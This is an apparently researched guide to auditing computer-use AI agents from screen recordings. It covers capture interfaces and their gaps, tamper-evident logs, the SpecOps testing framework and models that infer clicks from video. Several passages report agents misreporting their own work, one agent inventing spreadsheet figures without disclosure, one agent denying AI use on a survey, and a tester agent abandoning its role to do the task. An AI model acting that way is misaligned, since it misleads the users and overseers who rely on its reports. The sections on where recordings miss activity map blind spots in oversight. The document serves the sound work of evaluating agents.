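On Windows, the Desktop Duplication interface supplies the current desktop image with two lists. Microsoft's *Desktop Duplication API* describes the first as a list of "dirty" regions, which are rectangles that the system has updated since the recorder processed the last image. The second contains "move" regions, which are blocks of pixels that the system copied from elsewhere on the screen, as it may do when a user drags a window. On a Mac, Apple's ScreenCaptureKit attaches similar information to each frame. *SCStreamFrameInfo* includes the areas that changed, the time of display and the scale of the image.

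Linux has two main display systems. The older one, X11, has an extension that sends a program an event when drawing alters part of a window. On the newer one, Wayland, programs usually receive screen images through a media service called PipeWire. Each image can come with a list of changed regions, which PipeWire calls *SPA_META_VideoDamage*.

These reports can cover much more of the screen than changed. *The DAMAGE Extension* (Packard and Anholt, 2007) guarantees that the X11 rectangles contain every pixel a drawing operation modified, but warns that they may contain significantly more. A program can ask X11 for every rectangle, only the newly damaged areas, one box around all the damage, or just a notice that something has changed. If it asks for one box, two one-letter changes in opposite corners produce a report that covers nearly the whole screen. Windows also merges regions when it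 runs out of space to list them, and sets a flag when it does.

The reported area is therefore a poor measure of how much changed. A recorder should use the report to decide where to look, then compare the pixels there with the last saved image. *ScreenAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-stage check of this kind in a program that examines Android apps for accessibility errors. The recorder listens for scrolling and changed window content events from Android's accessibility service. After either event, it captures a screenshot and the view hierarchy, which is Android's description of the elements on the screen. It then discards the capture if no pixels have changed.

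That last step can be a problem for an audit because two screens can look identical while their view hierarchies differ, for example when a button becomes disabled without changing its appearance. An auditor who collects both screenshots and view hierarchies should compare both. ScreenAudit also shows that an observing tool can change what appears on the screen. Android's screen reader draws a green frame around the element it is reading, and the frame appeared in the screenshots until Zhong and colleagues built a version of the screen reader that could hide it.

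Missing reports are a more serious problem than oversized ones. The X11 server can't detect what some programs draw directly on the graphics hardware. Packard and Anholt added a way for such programs to report their own changes, but it works only if the programs use it. Apps that draw their own interface may likewise send Android few accessibility events.

A slow recorder can also lose reports. Adam (2025), in *Remote Desktop*, a bug report to the KDE desktop project, describes a remote-desktop program that occasionally displayed a corrupted picture. To find the cause, Adam made the program pause for half a second at each frame. If he maximised and minimised a window during the pause, PipeWire dropped a frame along with its list of changes, so the program missed those changes. He saw the same behaviour on GNOME, the other major Linux desktop. The KDE developer who replied thought nothing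 could be done in KDE and the program's workaround was correct. The program checks each frame's sequence number and, after a gap, treats the entire display as changed. A recorder on Wayland should do the same and also log the gap, because a brief notice may have appeared and disappeared during it.

Windows provides a count that serves a similar purpose. According to Microsoft's *DXGI_OUTDUPL_FRAME_INFO structure (dxgi1_2.h)*, each image comes with the number of desktop updates since the recorder processed the previous image. If the number is 3, the recorder has the latest state of the screen but may have missed two earlier ones. Saving the number with each image adds almost no overhead and lets the auditor later identify where the recording is complete and where it may not be.

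Windows can deliver the pointer separately from the picture, in which case the recorder has to draw it. The coordinates Windows supplies are for the top left corner of the pointer's image, not the hot spot, which is the point where a click registers. The two nearly coincide for an arrow, but a crosshair's hot spot is in the middle, so an auditor who confuses them could place a click on the wrong row of a table. Windows provides the hot spot's position with the pointer's shape, so the recorder can save it along with the coordinates.

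VNC, a widely used system for operating one computer from another, sends changed rectangles of the screen over a network. *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol* (Richardson and Levine, 2011) specifies that the server sends an update only when the viewer requests one. If the viewer or the network is slow, the server can skip states that came and went between two requests. Richardson and Levine present this as an advantage because it reduces traffic. To miss fewer of these states, an auditor should run the recorder on a fast connection to the server and have it request a new update as soon as it receives the last one.

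Chrome can stream a single web page through DevTools, its interface for inspecting and controlling the browser. Chromium's published definitions mark this screencast feature as experimental. Each frame comes with the scroll position, the page's scale and usually a timestamp, but no list of changed regions, so the recorder has to compare pixels to find what changed. The recorder can request every frame or every nth frame, set the image quality and limit the size. For evidence, it is best to capture every frame as PNG, which loses no detail, with a size limit no smaller than the page. DevTools also has a screenshot command that can include parts of the page outside the visible area. These screenshots are useful for inspecting the page, but they may contain text that never appeared on the display.

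### Agents on a remote screen

These facilities are little help when the agent works on the vendor's computer and the auditor can record only the live view. Windows or macOS will report which regions of the auditor's own monitor changed as the browser window redrew the video, but not which part of the remote desktop the vendor's system redrew.

The stream also limits what any recorder can capture. If the vendor sends five frames a second, recording the monitor at 30 only produces six copies of each frame. The auditor can measure the limit before the audit by asking the agent to open a test page that displays numbers for 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. The numbers that appear in the recording roughly show the shortest event the live view can deliver. Lines of text in decreasing sizes on the same page show how much detail survives compression.

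A stalled connection is easy to mistake for an idle agent. The periodic frames show that the recorder was running, but they look the same whether the remote screen was still or the stream had frozen. An auditor can tell the two apart if the remote desktop has a clock that shows seconds. The recorder ignores the clock when it checks whether the screen has changed, but keeps it in the saved images. If the clock stops for 20 seconds and then jumps ahead, the recording has a 20-second gap.

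The viewer must stay open, uncovered and large enough to show the stream at full size. The agent may keep working after the auditor closes the viewer. If the vendor offers a replay afterwards, as AWS and Microsoft do for some products, the auditor can compare it with the recording and ask the vendor about any image that appears in only one of them.

### Gaps in the recording

Gaps can occur on the auditor's own machine too, and the recorder should log the cause of each one. Apple's *SCFrameStatus* makes this easier by distinguishing an idle display, where there is no new frame because nothing changed, from a blank display and a suspended stream. All three leave the recorder without a new image, but only the idle status is evidence that the screen stayed the same.

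Some programs, including some video players and password managers, protect their content from capture, and the protected area appears black in the recording. Windows sets a flag when an image might contain such an area. The flag doesn't show where the area is or confirm that anything is missing, so the auditor has to look for the black rectangle. If the agent's harness uses the same capture interface, the agent may have seen a black rectangle too, which could explain a puzzling click.

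Capture on Windows can also stop altogether. Microsoft warns that the connection to the desktop typically becomes invalid when a different type of image appears on it. When this happens, a recorder has to reconnect and log how long that took. If it just keeps its last image, the display will appear not to have changed.

A recorder misses anything that happens outside the display, window or page it captures. Microsoft's *Desktop duplication* says that an application can duplicate one or more of the active displays, so a recorder set up for one monitor misses a window that the agent opens on another. Recording a single window, as framewatch does, misses any dialog that opens as a separate window. A Chrome screencast covers one page, so it misses what the agent does after opening a link in a new tab. Browsers generally stop drawing hidden tabs to save power, so even a recorder attached to every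 tab may get no new images from those in the background. The simplest precaution is to give the agent a machine with a single display and record all of it. A list of open tabs and windows, saved with each image, shows the auditor what else was open.

Compression losses are harder to notice because the image looks complete. A low-quality JPEG can make an 8 look like a 3. A recorder with direct access to the display can avoid this problem by saving lossless images. With a compressed stream, the auditor should treat small characters as uncertain and look for the same text at a larger size elsewhere in the recording.

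### Keeping the recording usable as evidence

A recording is much more useful when the auditor can align it with other records, which depends on the clocks that timestamped them. Suppose the recording shows the Send button changing colour at 10:15:02.3 and the action log has a click on it at 10:15:02.5. If the recorder's clock was 0.4 seconds behind the log's, the click came first, even though the timestamps put it after the colour change.

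One way to measure the difference between the recorder's clock and the clock on the agent's machine is to run a small program on that machine that flashes a coloured square and logs the time. If the square appears in the recording 0.18 seconds after its logged time at the start of the run and 0.30 seconds after it at the end, the clocks drifted apart by 0.12 seconds. Assuming a steady drift, the auditor can subtract 0.24 seconds from the recorded time of an event halfway through. The result can't be more precise than the interval between screen captures, which is 0.1 seconds at ten captures a second. Windows takes each frame's time from a counter instead of the time of day, so a recorder on Windows should log the counter and the time of day together at the start and end of the run.

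The auditor may have no timestamped log to align with the recording. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent runs through a rule-checking program and found that the logs never included timestamps. On a machine the auditor controls, a separate program can log mouse and keyboard events with their times. If the agent operates the desktop through VNC, a relay between them can log these events, because the protocol sends a message for each key press, key release and pointer movement, including the pointer's coordinates and buttons. The messages don't include the time, so the relay has to add it. If the connection is encrypted, the relay must be one of its endpoints. An agent that fills in a form through the page structure may not produce mouse or keyboard events, in which case the form will change in the recording with no matching input in the log.

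The auditor may also need to show that nobody has altered the recording. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image file gives a different string. In Shah and Kathrotia's proposed design, each record also contains the hash of the previous one, so editing, deleting or reordering a record breaks the chain. They designed it for the agent's harness, which the auditor of a closed product can't modify, but a screen recorder can chain its images in the same way. In their tests, records averaged only 524 bytes, and the median time to log one was under a tenth of a millisecond.

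The chain doesn't protect against tampering by the person who holds it, because someone who can rewrite the whole store can change an image and recompute every later hash. Shah and Kathrotia explicitly exclude this case from the attacks they defend against. An auditor who might be accused of this should send the final hash to another party, such as the client or the vendor, as soon as the run ends. Even then, the hash shows only that the files haven't changed since the auditor sent it, not that the recorder was pointed at the right screen.

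To save space and protect privacy, Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only cropped regions, storing only the differences between frames, or removing personal data before archiving. Each method weakens the recording as evidence. A crop around the Send button may cut off a warning at the top of the window. If the recorder saves only differences, one damaged file spoils every image from that point until the next complete frame. To limit the damage, the recorder can store a complete frame at least every 30 seconds.

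Redacting frames before archiving them is the most harmful, because nobody can later check what was under the black box. If the vendor claims that the hidden part contained an instruction to the agent, the auditor cannot disprove it. It is better to encrypt the original frames, limit who can open them and circulate redacted copies. The log should contain the hashes of both versions and the name of whoever redacted the frames. A reviewer who doubts a redaction can then ask someone with access to compare the two versions.

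Keeping the originals means keeping everything that was on the screen, which may include passwords, access codes and other people's messages. An input log can reveal even more than the images, since a password field shows dots while the log contains the characters typed. Maria didn't agree to have her email recorded, and many countries restrict how an employer may monitor people who use its computers. The auditor should get permission from the owner of the account and of the machine, check the local rules, and set a date for deleting the files.

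In a planned test, the auditor can avoid most of this by using a new account and invented correspondents and turning off notifications. Someone investigating a real incident has to use the real mailbox. If someone must type a password during the session, pausing both the recorder and the input log is safer than redacting them later, provided the log states when the pause began and ended and who asked for it.

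## Tests of finished products from the screen: SpecOps

An auditor with a complete recording still has to decide whether the agent did its job. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automates that decision for finished agents. The framework creates a task, gives it to an agent, records the screen and reports any faults it finds. It is a black-box test, so it needs no access to the agent's code, prompts or internal trace. The team, from Purdue University and the University of Texas at San Antonio, published it at ICSE, a software engineering conference.

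Testing the model behind a product is easier than testing the product itself, but the results may not carry over. *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark of how agents cope with manipulative web design, used a sample agent that OpenAI provides to developers. The sample agent ran on the same model as Operator, OpenAI's commercial agent at the time. The researchers had no access to Operator's implementation, so they warned that it might behave differently.

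### From a feature to a recorded run

SpecOps captures the display whenever it changes. Ahmed and colleagues give two reasons for this. They argue that in most finished GUI agents "key runtime traces can only be captured visually", which is true of some products and plans but not others. Also, the five agents in their study run in a terminal, on web pages, in a browser extension and on the desktop, and all of them show something on the screen. SpecOps therefore controls every agent with a mouse and keyboard and monitors it through images.

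A test has four phases, each run by AI models with their own instructions and tools. One of the paper's examples is a test of the "email reply" feature in ProxyAI, a closed commercial agent that cost $20 a month.

In the first phase, a model acting as Test Architect writes the starting conditions, the prompt and the expected result. In one test, it specified an inbox containing an email from David that asked for quarterly projections, and a prompt telling ProxyAI to reply with them. A second model, the Test Analyst, found that the projections didn't exist and added a step to create them. Without that step, ProxyAI could have failed because of a mistake in the test. The expected result must also allow any reasonable route. An agent can find David's email by searching or scrolling, and a test that accepts only one of these would wrongly fail an agent that used the other.

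The Infrastructure Manager then prepares the environment. For email, its only function sends a new message to the test account from a fixed domain. It can't change the date of a message or edit the inbox, so it adapts the test when it is unable to set up a condition. In the example, it wrote a message from David Peterson to "John" and made up plausible figures for the reply.

In the third phase, the Engineer opens ProxyAI, enters the prompt and monitors the run. Its keyboard tool checks whether the typed text appeared on the screen. If the text is missing because the Engineer didn't select the input field, it tries again immediately. The screen captures and the Engineer's commentary go to the fourth phase, validation, where two more models look for bugs.

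### The Investigator and the Judge

If the agent's task was to change something, the Investigator carries out environment probes. The Judge compares these findings, the captures and the commentary with the expected result. To work through so much material, it first writes a set of questions about the evidence and then answers them. It reports a bug under any of five conditions:

1. The agent deviated unreasonably from the expected behaviour.
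2. The agent misreported something to the user.
3. The fault affected whether the agent completed the task.
4. The fault affected the quality of the result.
5. The agent required unreasonable intervention from the user.

A probe alone is often enough to check the third and fourth conditions. The second requires both the agent's message and an independent check of what the agent claims. The fifth requires a record of the run, because a correct email in the sent folder looks the same whether the user had to help once or ten times.

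In the ProxyAI test, the captures covered the run, and the Investigator then opened the sent folder and found a reply with the requested projections. A check only for a sent reply containing the projections would have passed. The Judge also read the signature, which was the unfilled placeholder "[your name]". Ahmed and colleagues don't say whether the placeholder was legible in the captures. Even if it was, a draft can change before the agent sends it, and the sent copy shows what went out. The placeholder is a fault whichever name belonged there, but they give the missing name as David. David had written to John, so the reply should have carried John's name.

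In the other example, Open Interpreter, an open-source agent that takes requests in a terminal and runs commands on the user's computer, was asked to back up data from the current directory ("./"). It used the user's home directory ("~/") instead and got a "not found" error. The screen showed the failed attempt. The probe found no backup files afterwards, which ruled out a successful retry that the captures had missed.

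However, the probe could not reveal the cause. An auditor can trace the failure to the wrong path only if the terminal shows the command or an error message containing the path. If a closed product showed only "Backup failed", an auditor could use the same probe to confirm the failure but would not learn the reason.

The same example shows why the tester must not do the task itself. Ahmed and colleagues also tried AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, as an alternative tester. When Open Interpreter returned its error, AutoGPT stopped acting as the tester and tried to make the backup. If it had succeeded, a later file check would have found the backup and wrongly attributed it to Open Interpreter.

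In some applications, testers have no check as direct as opening a sent folder. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of agents in commercial phone apps, points out that these apps hide their backend state, so testers often rely on fragile descriptions of the interface or on matching screens. It uses tiered guidelines to evaluate runs without access to that state. When evidence is this limited, an evaluator should be able to leave a question open. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* retrieves individual screenshots and tool results as questions arise, inspects the live application, and can list a question as unresolved in its final report. The SpecOps results have no unresolved category and record only whether the Judge reported a bug.

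### Results on five agents

Ahmed and colleagues ran 99 tests, one for each feature they could test on each agent. They took the features from the agents' documentation and existing benchmarks. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latest Claude model available to them, for every role in SpecOps.

Human annotators then reviewed the same runs. They confirmed 164 of the bugs SpecOps reported, rejected 15 as false and found 26 that it had missed. Precision is the share of reported bugs that were real, and recall is the share of known bugs that SpecOps reported:

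precision = 164 / (164 + 15) = 0.92

recall = 164 / (164 + 26) = 0.86

The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.89. The table gives these results for each agent, with precision and recall calculated from the counts.

| Agent | Type and task | Tests | Found | False | Missed | Precision | Recall | Mean cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxyAI | Closed; web; email | 17 | 28 | 3 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | $1.06, 11.4 min |
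| Self-Operating Computer | Open; desktop; email | 17 | 47 | 4 | 14 | 0.92 | 0.77 | $1.58, 12.4 min |
| TaxyAI | Open; browser extension; email | 16 | 53 | 1 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.88 | $0.77, 8.3 min |
| Open Interpreter | Open; terminal; files | 20 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | $0.42, 5.0 min |
| Autonomous HR Chatbot | Open; web chat; staff questions | 29 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | $0.20, 3.7 min |
| All | | 99 | 164 | 15 | 26 | 0.92 | 0.86 | About $0.73, under 8 min |

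ProxyAI is the only closed product, so its row is the most relevant to an auditor without internal records. SpecOps found 28 of its 33 known bugs, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 93% if the bugs were independent, but several came from the same run, so the real uncertainty is larger. Nobody can repeat the test on the original product, because Salesforce acquired the company behind it and the site has closed.

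SpecOps found 128 of the 154 known bugs (83%) in the three email agents and all 36 in the terminal agent and the chatbot. The difference may arise because the terminal agent and the chatbot show most of their work as text, which a model can read more reliably than a busy mail page. The tasks also differed, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the display. For someone auditing an agent that works in graphical applications, 83% is a better guide than the overall 86%.

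A tester can also blame an agent for a problem in the test environment. To check for this, the team deliberately caused 20 setup failures, including lost internet connections and full disks. SpecOps retried, gave up and reported no bugs in the agent.

### How much the captures contributed

The study shows that a system with screen captures, probes and specialised models can find many faults in finished agents. No experiment removes the captures, so the study doesn't show how many of those faults SpecOps would have found without them. For example, the placeholder in John's email was in the sent folder, where the Investigator could read it.

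The comparisons with other testers don't answer this question. Ahmed and colleagues compared SpecOps with AutoGPT and with test scripts written in advance by a language model. AutoGPT delivered the prompt to the agent in only 11 of 99 tests and found no bugs. The scripts delivered it in 49, and in those runs they found 13 of the 44 bugs that annotators recognised. The scripts also crashed when an agent did something unexpected, and they completed only a quarter of their planned validation steps. Any of these differences could explain the gap between SpecOps and the other testers.

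To test the value of the captures directly, the same Judge could review the same runs three times: with captures and probes, with captures alone, and with probes alone. The number of bugs it found only when it had the captures would measure that value.

The paper also doesn't report how often SpecOps checks the display or how large a change must be to trigger a capture, so a reader can't tell whether the recorder would have saved a small tick in a checkbox or a notice that lasted 0.4 seconds. It also doesn't report how many of the 26 missed bugs were absent from the images and how many were visible but misread.

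Recall has a further limit. The annotators counted a missed bug only if they recognised it in the run. Suppose an agent replied correctly to David but also read a private message in the background, and neither the captures nor the probes showed this. The fault would be missing from the count of SpecOps's failures as well as its successes. If there were h such hidden faults, the true recall would be

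164 / (190 + h)

With 30 hidden faults, it would be 75% instead of 86%. The study gives no way to estimate h. Four of its five agents were open source, so the researchers could have added logging to them and compared the internal traces with the Judge's reports. That would have revealed some of the hidden faults and tested whether the screen is an adequate substitute for a trace.

The scores also don't measure whether the Judge located the step that caused a bug. Ahmed and colleagues present the captures as evidence for finding root causes, but they count a bug as found when the Judge and the annotators agree that it occurred.

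### Agents' reports of their own work

According to Ahmed and colleagues, the scripts frequently relied on the agent's own account when they should have checked the environment. Such a script would accept "I have replied to David" without opening the sent folder. The scripts left out 90 necessary validation steps, all in the tests of the three email agents. SpecOps left out 24, 22 of them with TaxyAI, where the team found on inspection that the Judge already had enough evidence.

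Ahmed and colleagues say that agents often misreport their actions but don't count how often. Evidence from other studies is mixed and comes largely from coding agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of agent failures and counts 679 cases (10.3%) in which the agent misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

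Both percentages are shares of the problems people found, so neither is the chance that a given report is false. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) comes closer to measuring that chance. It gave coding agents small tasks with a tempting shortcut and compared what they changed on disk with what they said. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 configurations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The exceptions, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to dismiss the problem, because an agent that misreports in 20% of runs would still have about a 7% chance of completing 12 without misreporting.

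### Other tests of commercial agents

Before SpecOps appeared, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied two closed products, ChatGPT agent and Manus, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They compared people and agents on 16 office tasks, and the two products accounted for 32 of the 64 agent runs. For those 32 runs, they worked from the screenshots and written thoughts that the products displayed. They had to infer the actions and knew their times only to the minute.

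The researchers first divided each run into steps by measuring how much the pixels changed between consecutive screenshots. This produced too many steps, for instance when someone zoomed in on a page, so a language model merged neighbouring steps that served the same goal and described each resulting step. In an automated check, 95.6% of the descriptions of agents' steps matched the recorded actions. The check used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that had written the descriptions. Its verdicts agreed moderately well with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

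A step description can match the visible actions and still miss the fault. In one task, an agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning this in its thought text. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases, step descriptions often just repeated the user's instruction. A step might be described as extracting data from five receipts when the agent had made up five entries. A reviewer needs the original bills to detect this, because the recording would look the same if the numbers were real.

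*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested two closed products, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, on 110 tasks. Each task required web research and a finished Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Neither product exposed a trace of its actions, so the researchers relied mainly on checking the finished files with programs and AI judges. In 82 of 100 sampled checks, the verdict matched an expert's.

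Comet met every requirement in three tasks, or 2.7%, and Atlas in none. On average, Comet passed 64.7% of the checks in a task and Atlas 40.6%. The comparison may favour Comet somewhat, because the team used Comet's output to find and correct errors in the checking programs. An open-source harness running the same model as Comet, Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 39.1% of the checks on average, which supports the case for testing finished products.

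A correct finished document doesn't prove that the agent visited a source, because the model may already know the facts from its training. Gill and colleagues counted 114 of their 189 checks for such visits as failures because no browsing trace was available for the task. If Comet had passed all 114, its share of all checks passed would rise from 65% to 69%. A recording of the browser could have settled many of these cases, since the address bar usually shows which site is open.

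Auditors can also build the evidence into the task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) had commercial browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity fill in an online survey that asked about AI use. Perplexity's agent admitted using AI in 27 of its 28 completed surveys. Claude identified itself correctly 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. The researchers knew which agent had filled in each survey, so they could check every answer without an execution trace.

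*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used test pages that measured keystrokes and mouse movements. On one page, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents each produced about 40 to 70 key presses and more than 150 pixels of mouse movement. In all 30 trials, the agents skipped another scenario, in which a button responded after a delay. Such pages record the input that a screen recording lacks, but only on websites the auditor controls, so they can't show what an agent typed into Gmail.

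## Inferring clicks and keystrokes from the frames

An auditor without an action log has to infer the agent's clicks and keystrokes from the recording. Suppose one saved frame shows an email from Maria in Gmail with an empty reply box, and in the next frame the box contains "Thursday at 3 works for me". The agent may have typed the text, pasted it or clicked a suggested reply, and all three can produce the same second frame.

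### Working backwards from a change

An auditor can infer clicks and keystrokes by hand from each pair of frames. The auditor compares the images to find the region that changed, then reads the text there before and after to see what the agent added or removed. The pointer's position just before the change suggests where a click may have landed. The auditor then lists the inputs that could have produced the change and chooses the one that explains it best.

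For an input a, the rule behind that choice is

P(a | before, after) ∝ P(after | before, a) × P(a | before)

The first factor on the right is how likely the input was to produce the second frame. The second factor is how likely the agent was to issue that input.

Suppose the reply box closes and "Message sent" appears. The agent may have clicked Send or pressed Ctrl+Enter, a shortcut that Gmail accepts. If this agent clicks 90% of the time and the frames don't show the pointer, the auditor can only say that a click is 90% likely. That figure comes entirely from the agent's habits, because both inputs produce the same notice. Now suppose the pointer is visible and still in the reply box, where it would be after 2% of clicks on Send and 90% of shortcuts. The probability of the shortcut rises from 10% to

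(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 83%

The pointer can be less informative about an agent's actions than about a person's, because software can move it to the target in a single jump or click inside a web page without moving the visible pointer.

Software engineers automated this kind of inference earlier to replay the actions in videos of phone bugs. V2S, from 2020, detects the dots that Android can draw where a finger touches the screen. GIFdroid, from 2022, matches frames to screens on a map of the app and looks for a path between those screens. An auditor may not have a map of the app or a recording made with touch dots turned on.

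### Inverse dynamics models

An inverse dynamics model predicts an action from the frames around it. Its simplest form is

p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where oₜ is the frame before the action aₜ and oₜ₊₁ is the frame after it. As *GROOT* (2023), a paper on learning from gameplay videos, explains, this is easier than choosing an agent's next action, because the model can use the result of the action as evidence. The model can also use a longer stretch of video. *GROOT* describes a Minecraft model from OpenAI of the form p(aₜ | oₜ₋₆₄:ₜ₊₆₄), which learned from about 2,000 hours of play and predicted actions with over 95% accuracy. A desktop is harder in one respect, since many inputs barely change the picture.

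Researchers build models that infer desktop clicks and keystrokes from video mainly to turn tutorials into training data for GUI agents. For that purpose, any input that would have had the same effect is good enough. An auditor needs to know which input the agent issued, so the published accuracy figures can overstate how accurate the models are for auditing.

In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer an action from the screenshots before and after it. The model predicts the type of action, its coordinates and any typed text. For training, they collected about 600,000 transitions by having a program act on live web pages, so they knew the true input for each one. On 100 held-out transitions for each of six action types, the model got both the type and the details right in 91.7% of cases, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model prompted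 to do the same job.

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from continuous video, which is closer to what an auditor would have. One model finds each action and its start and end times, and a second works out the details, such as where a click landed. The researchers tested the first model on 23 hours of recordings with 20,282 logged inputs. They tested the second on YouTube tutorials without logged inputs, so reviewers judged whether each of 500 predictions would plausibly have produced the change on the screen.

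| Input | Song and colleagues: type and details correct | Lu and colleagues: precision | Recall | Details plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 95% | 88% | 76% | 71% |
| Scroll | 93% | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| Typing | 86% | 89% | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | Not tested as one action | 78% | 52% | 37% |
| Key press | Not covered | 40% | 8% | 36% |
| All types tested | 92% | 88% | 70% | 66% |

The detector did by far the worst on key presses. It found only about 70 of 842, and most of the key presses it reported were false. Most of the clicks it reported were real, but it missed about a quarter of the actual clicks. An auditor could therefore use such a tool to find clicks worth checking, but couldn't rely on it to show that the agent didn't click. If the rates for finding a click and for working out its details applied to the same video, the two models together would recover plausible details for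 only about 54% of clicks.

The higher figures in *Watch and Learn* come from an easier test. Song and colleagues gave the model frames from immediately before and after a known action, so it didn't have to find the action first. They had also discarded every transition in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, apart from deliberate waits, and a thin tick in a checkbox may change only about 30. The typed text came from a list of about 5,000 common English words, which are easier to recover than a password or an invoice number.

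*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) later tested eight recent general models on desktop programs, using 1,550 pairs of frames from recordings of people doing office work on Linux. For each pair, the model had to name one of five kinds of input and supply its details. The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. The click score is less impressive than it looks because 70.8% of the pairs showed clicks, so a program that always answered "click" would have an F1 of 0.83 (precision 0.708, recall 1).

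Human reviewers had also removed pairs that didn't clearly show the action's effect or fitted more than one action. Across the benchmark's two tasks, they kept 2,013 of 3,209 candidates. An auditor can't discard the unclear parts of a run, which may be the parts in dispute.

The benchmark's other task shows why recordings need reliable timestamps. Models received three shuffled screenshots from one recording, taken seconds or minutes apart, and had to put them in order. The best model ordered all three correctly in 65.1% of cases, and models often repeated the order they were given.

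The inputs in these tests came from people or from a program that acted at random, not from GUI agents. An agent may paste a whole paragraph at once or issue ten inputs in a second, so accuracy on agent recordings could be lower. An auditor who plans to rely on such a model should first try it on a run with known inputs.

### Errors in time and position

These studies give little evidence of how far off an inferred time is. Lu and colleagues describe their detector as precise to the millisecond, but they counted a prediction as correct if it named the right type of action and overlapped the true interval at all. If the agent clicked at 7.9 seconds, a predicted click lasting from 2 to 8 seconds would pass. The training videos had four frames a second, so neighbouring frames were 250 milliseconds apart.

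An auditor can usually treat the first frame that shows an input's effect as the latest possible time for that input. The earliest possible time is harder to set because programs respond at different speeds. If a website takes 1.5 seconds to open a page, the click happened 1.5 seconds before the page appeared. A button that changes colour when pressed gives a much closer estimate of when the click happened.

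Song and colleagues specify position by dividing each side of the screen into 1,000 steps, or about 2 pixels per step across a display 1,920 pixels wide. In practice the resolution is coarser, because the model first shrinks the image to about 704 pixels on each side. They score coordinates as right or wrong without giving a tolerance, so their 95% for clicks can't be converted into an error in pixels.

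The exact position of a click matters mainly when two targets are close together, since a click anywhere on the Send button does the same thing. When targets are close, the program's response often shows which one the agent hit. Pillai and colleagues found that models had more trouble identifying the type of input than locating it. Once a model recognised a drag, it generally placed the endpoints well.

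### Inputs that the frames cannot settle

Some inputs would stay ambiguous even with a perfect model. Pillai and colleagues describe the state of a desktop as

sₜ = (vₜ, hₜ, pₜ, rₜ, cₜ)

The state sₜ consists of what is visible (v), hidden application state such as the clipboard (h), saved files (p), running processes (r) and the context of the task (c). A screenshot is a rendering of this state, oₜ = R(sₜ), and different states can produce the same or nearly the same image. For example, screenshots of a saved and an unsaved document may differ by only a single character in the title bar.

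| What the frames show | Explanations that fit | What an input log adds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No input; a click that did nothing; Ctrl+C | Whether there was an input, and which |
| A document becomes "Saved" | A click on Save; a menu command; Ctrl+S; automatic saving | The click or keys, or the absence of both |
| A checkbox becomes ticked | One click; three quick clicks; the space bar | The number and kind of inputs |
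| Eight dots in a password field | Typing; pasting; the browser's saved password | The keys, if the agent typed them |
| A new message in the inbox | New mail; a refresh that the agent requested | Whether an input came just before it |

A click with no visible effect can still matter. If the agent clicks "Pay" twice while a page is loading, the recording may look the same as if it had clicked once, even though the shop may have received two orders. The bank statement would show the second payment, but not whether a second click or a fault in the shop's software caused it.

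Keyboard shortcuts are a common source of ambiguity. Song and colleagues left them out of their model, reasoning that most have an equivalent in a menu or toolbar. When several sequences of inputs look the same, their method chooses the shortest. This works for training an agent to save files, but an auditor who relied on the output might report that the agent clicked Save when it had pressed Ctrl+S.

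One way to avoid this mistake is to describe the action at the level the frames support. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels: the physical operation, its function and consequence in the interface, the method it belongs to and the goal of the task. Clicking Save and pressing Ctrl+S are different physical operations with the same consequence. If the title bar changes from "Edited" to "Saved", the auditor can report that the program indicated a save without specifying the physical operation. That operation may not matter to a client who wants to know whether the file is safe, but it does matter in a dispute about whether the agent used a button that its instructions prohibited.

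Clipboard use is harder to audit because copying usually changes nothing on the screen. If the agent selects an account number in one program and the same number later appears in a web form, copying and pasting is a good explanation, but the agent could also have read the number from a screenshot and typed it. If it copied the number and never pasted it, the recording would show only the selection.

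Inputs between two saved frames can also cancel out. An agent that types "Thursday at 2", deletes the 2 and types 3 leaves the same final text as one that types "Thursday at 3" from the start. Continuous video may show the correction. Models that output one action for each pair of frames can't output all three steps.

A particular risk of automated labelling is that it will attribute changes a program makes by itself to the agent. The five answers available in *Desktop-Delta Bench* are all inputs, so a model that gives one of them for every change will attribute a newly arrived email to the agent. *Watch and Learn* includes "wait" as an answer, and the model got it right 97% of the time. However, the test waits lasted half a second, and a web page often stays the same for that long. The score may therefore mostly reflect how well the model recognises two identical images, which is much easier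 than recognising that the agent didn't cause a change.

### Turning each step into a written account

A long run can have hundreds of steps, and a written account makes them easier to review. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) call such an account a behaviour narrative and use these narratives to choose the best of several attempts at the same task.

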